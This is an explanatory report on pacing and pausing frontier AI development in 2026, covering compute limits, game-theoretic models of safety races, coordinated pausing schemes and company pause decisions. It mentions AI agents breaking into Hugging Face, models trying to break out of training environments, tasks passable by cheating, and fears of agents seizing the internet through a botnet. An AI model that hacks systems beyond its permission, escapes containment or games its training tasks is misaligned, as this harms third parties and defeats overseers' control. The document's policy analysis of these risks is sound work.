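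A training limit could prevent this kind of accident if officials set it below the level where the danger begins and kept lowering it, but nobody knows what that level is. At g = 3, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in 4.2 years to keep the same abilities out of reach. By then it would have to cover a run that 290 H100s could finish in 100 days. Barnett therefore thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would also require some restrictions on research into better methods. Customer checks add little, because the companies most likely to build such a model would pass them.

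Runaway self-improvement is harder to contain once it starts. Once a model can do AI research, a company could advance quickly through inference and small experiments without crossing a training threshold. A training limit would therefore have to take effect before anyone built such a model. After that, a government would need to limit how much inference goes into AI research, and so find out what the chips are doing. If compute is the bottleneck, as Ho suspects, limiting inference would slow progress considerably. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicts that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, but its model rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

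Compute controls can concentrate power further. BlueDot Impact warns that a government-run chip reserve or a single national project could leave very few people with access to the most advanced AI. Export controls and customer checks also let governments and cloud companies decide who may compete. A ceiling on training that applied to everyone, including governments, would counter this concentration, because the leaders would have to stop at the ceiling while others caught up, much as happened with handwriting software. But the leaders would still own more chips and could run many more copies of their models.

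### Who gets compute for safety and defence

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Governments and companies can direct compute to researchers who study AI's dangers and to people who defend against them, but the known programmes are small compared with commercial ones.

The American and British programmes that give academics access to compute are the National AI Research Resource and the AI Research Resource. Britain's largest machine for this, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. One project using the whole machine for 100 days could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of what it took to train GPT-6 Astra. That is plenty for experiments on open-weight models but too little to train anything near the frontier. Inside companies, safety teams compete with product teams for chips. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had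 secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team responsible for that research the next year, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

The largest effort to help defenders is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. The credits were worth a little more than one day of the company's revenue at its March 2026 rate. About 150 more organisations joined in May, including some in power, water and healthcare.

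Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month. By October the total was at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). But Anthropic had already said in May that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part.

Repairs have fallen far behind findings. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November. Anthropic's public record marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September, while the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. The record may be incomplete, because it was updated in infrequent batches and VulnCheck could not reconcile it with Anthropic's earlier claim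 of 421 fixes. Even 421 would have been under 2% of the findings at the time.

Not every reported flaw needs fixing. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Defenders also have other help, including open-weight models. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

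Still, repairs are arriving too slowly for the time left. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, they would match the hacking ability of April 2026 between August and November. AISI cautions that the jump in ability that April was unusually large, so open-weight models may take longer to catch up. Most of Glasswing's money went to finding flaws. Paying people to check reports, write repairs and get updates to users would probably improve security more now than finding another 10,000 flaws.

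## Why rival developers rarely slow down alone, and how a joint pause would work

Repairing software, testing a new model and learning how to control it all take time. A developer that slows down to make time for this work risks falling behind rivals that don't. Whether the leading companies could slow down together depends largely on what each would gain by breaking an agreement to do so.

### Two forms of the competitive trap

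Suppose firms A and B each choose whether to slow down for safety work or race ahead. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The payoffs are invented numbers that cover everything a firm cares about, including profit and its own losses in a disaster.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

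Now suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the firm fears that a rushed model would cause a disaster that hurt it too. A's best choice is now to slow if B slows and to race if B races. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the condition under which A should slow:

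p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability A assigns to B slowing. A's payoff is a if both slow, b if only A slows, c if only A races, and d if both race. With the payoffs of the assurance game, A should slow if p is above 50%. If slowing alone would ruin A, so that b is −4, A should slow only if p is above 83%.

Verification helps in an assurance game because it raises p. If an inspector confirms that B has stopped, A has no reason to keep racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, this confirmation is not enough, because A still prefers the 5 it gets from racing to the 3 it gets from slowing. The firms also need a penalty for racing. If inspectors catch a racing firm with probability q and the firm then loses F, slowing becomes the better choice once q × F is more than 2. A penalty of 3 works if inspectors always catch cheats, but if they catch only half of them, it must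 exceed 4.

Rivals can impose a penalty themselves by ending the pause. If they do, a firm that cheats for one year gains 2 in that year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating benefits the firm only if it cares little about the future. Askell and colleagues expect repeated dealings of this kind to make cooperation easier, but they also say that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round. A firm that used a secret head start to automate its research might never face retaliation.

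Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, bases its title on the fact that any company slowing alone risks losing the race. That risk exists in both games, which differ in whether a company would keep racing after its rivals had stopped. Public statements are weak evidence of what a company would do, because a firm in either game benefits from persuading the others to slow.

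In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause that would let developers check that their rivals had stopped, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. Anthropic's plan could be enough in an assurance game, where each developer prefers to pause if the others do. OpenAI's could also work in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer gains by continuing whatever the others do, because governments can punish developers that break the rules.

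Firms may have different incentives to slow down because they disagree about the danger. If firm A fears a catastrophe and firm B thinks the danger is exaggerated, A would slow down alongside B, but B would race whatever A did. A knows this, so it races too. The least worried of the leading developers can therefore set the pace for everyone.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

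The payoff table treats caution as all or nothing, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

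A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at:

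s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this value is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. Safety increases with µ because a team gains less by skipping precautions when skill matters more.

If every team can see the others' capability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ ÷ e, so the leader sets its safety at that limit. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

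The table applies the model's formulas to four cases and gives the probability of a disaster in each.

| Teams | e | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. In the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

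The most capable team wins in all these cases, as it would if every team took full precautions. The teams take extra risk without changing who finishes first, so a binding agreement would be very valuable to them.

Real competition is less final than this, because companies release new models every few months and one that comes second can try again. Askell and colleagues think companies would still feel pressure to hurry in such an endless race if the leaders were close together. The warning drawn from the race model also applies to information about capability, whereas a pause requires information about compliance. Inspectors could confirm that a company had stopped training without telling its rivals how good the unfinished AI model was.

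### How developers could change the payoffs

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, argue that companies can make cooperation more likely by working on each term in the paper's condition. Companies can build trust (p), make joint caution more rewarding (a), limit the losses of a firm that slows alone (b), and reduce what a firm gains by racing alone (c). Cooperation also becomes more attractive the worse a full race looks to everyone (d).

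They suggest that developers correct mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far their interests conflict, work together on safety research, open more of their work to oversight, and reward companies that meet high standards. In the example above, anything that lowered a lone racer's payoff by 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. According to the paper, this is because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

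Industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects power plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a federal regulator monitors it and can impose serious sanctions. AI companies that wanted a lasting pause would probably need similar backing from a regulator.

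The paper assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but accepts that there may be none, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the advantage does exist, cooperation is harder when the leading developers are closely matched, because one can overtake another by cheating briefly.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, set out a procedure for a joint slowdown. It ties the pause to test results and has five steps:

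1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers are told, and they pause related work.
4. Developers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme. The table shows a likely division of roles in each.

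| Version | Who triggers the pause | Who judges the evidence | Who lifts the pause | What deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer whose model fails | Each developer | Each developer | Public pressure |
| Agreement | The developer whose model fails, which must tell the others | Whoever the agreement names | The developers, under agreed conditions | Penalties in the agreement |
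| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under agreed conditions | The auditor's checks and contract penalties |
| Required by law | The developer or a regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Fines and orders |

Suppose four developers have hired the same auditor. The auditor tests an unfinished model at company A and finds that it can break into a well-defended network without human help, which counts as a failure under the developers' agreement. The auditor triggers the pause, so company A stops training the model and bars its staff from using it for other work.

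The auditor then tells the other three companies which test the model failed, but not how A built it. Company B stops training its own model, which is similar in size. Company C's models are much smaller, so it continues training below an agreed ceiling. Company D has already released a model as large as A's. The auditor tests that model too, and D has to restrict access to it if it fails.

Company A may object that the test gave its model an unrealistic hint. Somebody has to settle the dispute quickly, and the auditor is poorly suited to judge a complaint about its own work. Under the agreement, a small panel of outside experts could rule on such appeals, and the pause would stay in force until they decide.

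Over the next two months, A builds monitoring that detects and blocks attacks by the model. The auditor spends an agreed number of hours trying to get past it, fails, and lets A resume. If B must stay paused until its own monitoring is ready, A gets a head start even though it caused the pause. But if everyone waits for the slowest company, one that is behind can drag out its safety work while it catches up in other ways. One compromise is to set a common restart date, after which only companies that aren't ready stay paused.

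The voluntary version depends much more on A, which would have to report its own failure, judge its own safeguards and decide when to restart. It can work only among companies that already trust one another. An agreement or a shared auditor gives each company more reason to trust the others, and a law can add penalties large enough to deter a company that would otherwise race. But a law applies only to companies within its jurisdiction, and a regulator may need months to do what a hired auditor does in weeks.

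All four versions depend on somebody finding the danger. A developer that knows a failed test will stop its work has a reason to test less rigorously, and a shared auditor paid by the developers may feel some of the same pressure. By notifying the others, A also reveals roughly how far it has got, and in the race model that kind of information raises the risk. Alaga and Schuett see competition law as another serious obstacle, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

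### Earlier promises to stop or step aside

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main companies, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

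No leading developer stopped. The letter offered no way to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, named no inspectors and set no test for resuming. A company that complied would have had to trust its rivals' claims that they were doing the same. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This promise needs no agreement with rivals. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years. In the race model, a company that would gladly help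 the winner has an enmity close to zero, so it has little reason to cut its precautions.

But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, so others could never rely much on the promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, leaves the promise out of *Our principles* (2026). He instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is closer to a joint pause than the charter's clause is, but he doesn't specify what would trigger it. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said more specifically that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased training compute.

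Company safety policies do include triggers for pausing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. It wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

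That commitment always had an exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2024 version of the policy widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

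OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. An internal safety group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI therefore decides when to halt, sets the standard for resuming and judges whether it has met that standard.

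The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had released such a system, publicly acknowledge the change to its safeguards, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

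The Critical level began to affect OpenAI's work in August 2026, when the company paused some training for two weeks. In September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

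Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry.

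Some observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, as thezvi describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they had already doubted that it would pause. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. In place of the pause commitment, the company now publishes regular risk reports, which also cover internal models it thinks pose significant extra risks.

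Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This delay would last only while Anthropic keeps a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the danger under control and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

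Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay if a careless competitor stays close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to it.

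## Training pauses, waiting periods and pacing plans

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but by August both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their training. In November, Anthropic also postponed its next large training run and promised to wait before using new models for AI research.

### What each delay slows

A company that pauses training after an incident stops the work it considers unsafe, typically reinforcement learning in which a model can run code or reach the internet. It fixes the set-up, then restarts that work. Smaller experiments, research on training methods and customer products usually continue.

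During a waiting period, which lasts a set number of days, a company's researchers may not use a finished model to help build better ones, though they can test it and keep using older models for research. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement by delaying when each generation of models starts to speed up work on the next.

A pretraining delay postpones the first and largest stage of training for the next model. Meanwhile, existing models stay on sale, small-scale research continues, and the company can use the chips for something else.

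The time gained from a waiting period depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it would make research m times as fast, a wait of w days delays the research by:

delay = w × (1 − 1/m)

If a new model would make research m times as fast, waiting w days to use it delays research by w − w ÷ m days, because researchers spend w days on work they could have finished in w ÷ m days with the model. If the model would make research 25% faster, a 14-day wait delays it by 2.8 days and a 90-day wait by 18. If the model would double the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. A waiting period therefore delays research only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help, and by much more once AI does most of the research.

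### Conditional offers in June, a joint request in July

OpenAI and Anthropic set out their positions a day apart. OpenAI published a plan for federal AI rules on 3 June, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published the next day, disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems in May. Anthropic expected it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to work, well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges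 disputes. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change which developer was ahead.

OpenAI soon added that it wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* objected that neither company had called for an actual slowdown. That is fair, since both asked only for the ability to slow down later. The timing also invited suspicion, because both companies had just filed to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) pointed out, and both were releasing new models every four to six weeks.

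In late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Like the June essays, the statement requests the means to slow down without proposing a date or limit.

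The letter's signatories were unusually senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

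### The August pauses

OpenAI describes its pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, it stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one by one and let each resume when it was safe. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff used smaller runs to study how the model behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued.

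OpenAI used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and extend its monitoring. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much inference compute as the activity it covers. If the system raises a top-priority alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This standing rule allows short pauses without waiting for OpenAI's executives to decide on a large one.

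On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused some reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. This pause was probably already under way when Anthropic made its earlier statement. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic stopped only its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), but outsiders could not have learned from the first statement that any training had stopped.

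By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. It had added a system that detects when a model tries to break out of its training environment, and it kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand. It had also briefly stopped testing unreleased models' hacking skills.

Anthropic had carried out a more orderly slowdown in April, with defined work to do and a test for restarting. It froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again. The company admits that some faulty environments still got through and may have contributed to the summer's incidents.

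Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause. Axios reported that she told her followers pacing should give companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which need not mean a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In August, each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither had agreed to match the other.

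### Amodei's September plan

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had persuaded him that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

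Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much about both from today's models. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

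His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects to need government support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
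3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them. He wants to keep export controls on China in place during these efforts.

### The November follow-up

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress pass a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The law would let the government block a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or releasing it.

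The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which no company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei prefers this to a ban because AI companies have used AI for years on routine jobs such as filtering data. He wants to rule out AI systems building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

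Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The wording lets the company decide which models count. The wait also starts when training ends, although a model still in training might already be good enough to help with research.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay is meant to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, "but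 far from all". Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gives up by doing this. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and now needed its chips for their later training. Another replied that a false announcement would probably provoke a whistleblower. Moving staff to security work is better evidence of a real sacrifice, because those people are no longer improving capabilities.

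### Where the other companies and the White House stand

OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position during the summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Congress should pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. In June OpenAI had stressed the role of governments, but it now also wants rival labs to develop voluntary standards immediately, "with or without government support". It wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Lehane promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe enough, but gives no figure for how long a delay should last.

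According to Semafor, the chief executive of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer, but that his company could not slow down alone. Zhao, of Meta, wrote beneath the July statement that AI may be progressing faster than society is ready for and that it should be developed responsibly. The signatories commented in a personal capacity, so his comment does not commit Meta to anything. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, but Musk's approval does not amount to a promise that xAI will delay a model.

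The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about slowing AI development. In July, Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, according to Axios. But in early September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials had opposed any moves to rein in AI development and had won all G20 members' support for guidelines favouring lighter regulation. Later that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It has also backed an accord that, by Amodei's account, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but none of this amounts to support for a mandatory slowdown.

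### Which commitments bind anyone

No law on pacing required any of the delays of 2026. The table separates what companies have done or written into policy from what they have only proposed.

| Measure | Kind of commitment | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's August pauses | Decisions already carried out | Each company |
| OpenAI's rule to halt work at the "Critical" level | Written company policy | OpenAI |
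| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Decision in force until at least January | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Public promise, described as an experiment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's offer to pause if others do | Stated expectation, with no system yet for checking | Anthropic |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company | Proposal for a law | Congress, if it passes one |

A company can give its promises some legal force. If Anthropic put the 14-day wait in the safety framework that California's SB 53 obliges it to follow, the state could penalise it for using a new model on the tenth day. A promise that appears only in an essay is much harder to enforce. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. But a company can still drop a promise by rewriting its framework, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August.

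### Whether the delays are long enough

Olle Häggström thinks these waiting periods are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

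Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay this by 84 days. He says this estimate is generous to Anthropic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If researchers kept working with older models, and each new model would have made them 25% faster, the formula above gives a total delay of about 17 days. On the same assumption, six legal waits of 60 to 90 days would give a delay of 72 to 108 days.

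Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a more detailed estimate. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
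|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and to cover even small improvements. In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A plausible reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, which happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model.

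Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals, while Lifland is measuring when dangerous AI arrives, so a delay can set one company back significantly and still make almost no difference to everyone else.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to avoid or delay it. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal with an example in which a fast race has an 80% chance of ending well if Anthropic takes part and a 60% chance if it doesn't, so leaving would double the chance of disaster. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals and that its departure would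 not lead any of them to slow down, both of which a company in the race has an obvious interest in believing.

Amodei answers the second assumption by arguing that a company has more influence if it stays. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which firms copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He argues that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by competing at the frontier. On this view, a rival that copied all of Anthropic's safety practices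 would still be moving too fast.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not want him to choose the speed of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei's plan relied on the industry to regulate itself and that all its proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors have influence because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubted that Amodei's fears came before his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was pressing ahead with its plan to sell shares. The company went public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay appeared.

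The November proposals address part of this criticism. A government that could block training runs would have real power over Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical, strongly agrees with him on state rules and liability. Lehane similarly argues that public rules should replace a system in which frontier labs largely write their own.

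Karpf's concern about self-interest is harder to dismiss. A waiting period hurts the leading company most in one respect, because it has the best model to hold back. But if every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its position for longer, which could suit Anthropic very well. Congress could reduce that advantage by having an independent agency set the length of the wait and decide which models it covers.

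### The lead over China

Many American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. Amodei shares this concern, and he rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Protecting model weights better would also help, since a lead of several months matters little if a rival can steal the model.

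This answer works for the delays that Anthropic has adopted. A six-week postponement or a 14-day wait fits easily within a lead that Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The answer works less well for the extra year or two that he hoped for in September, which would use up the whole lead and more.

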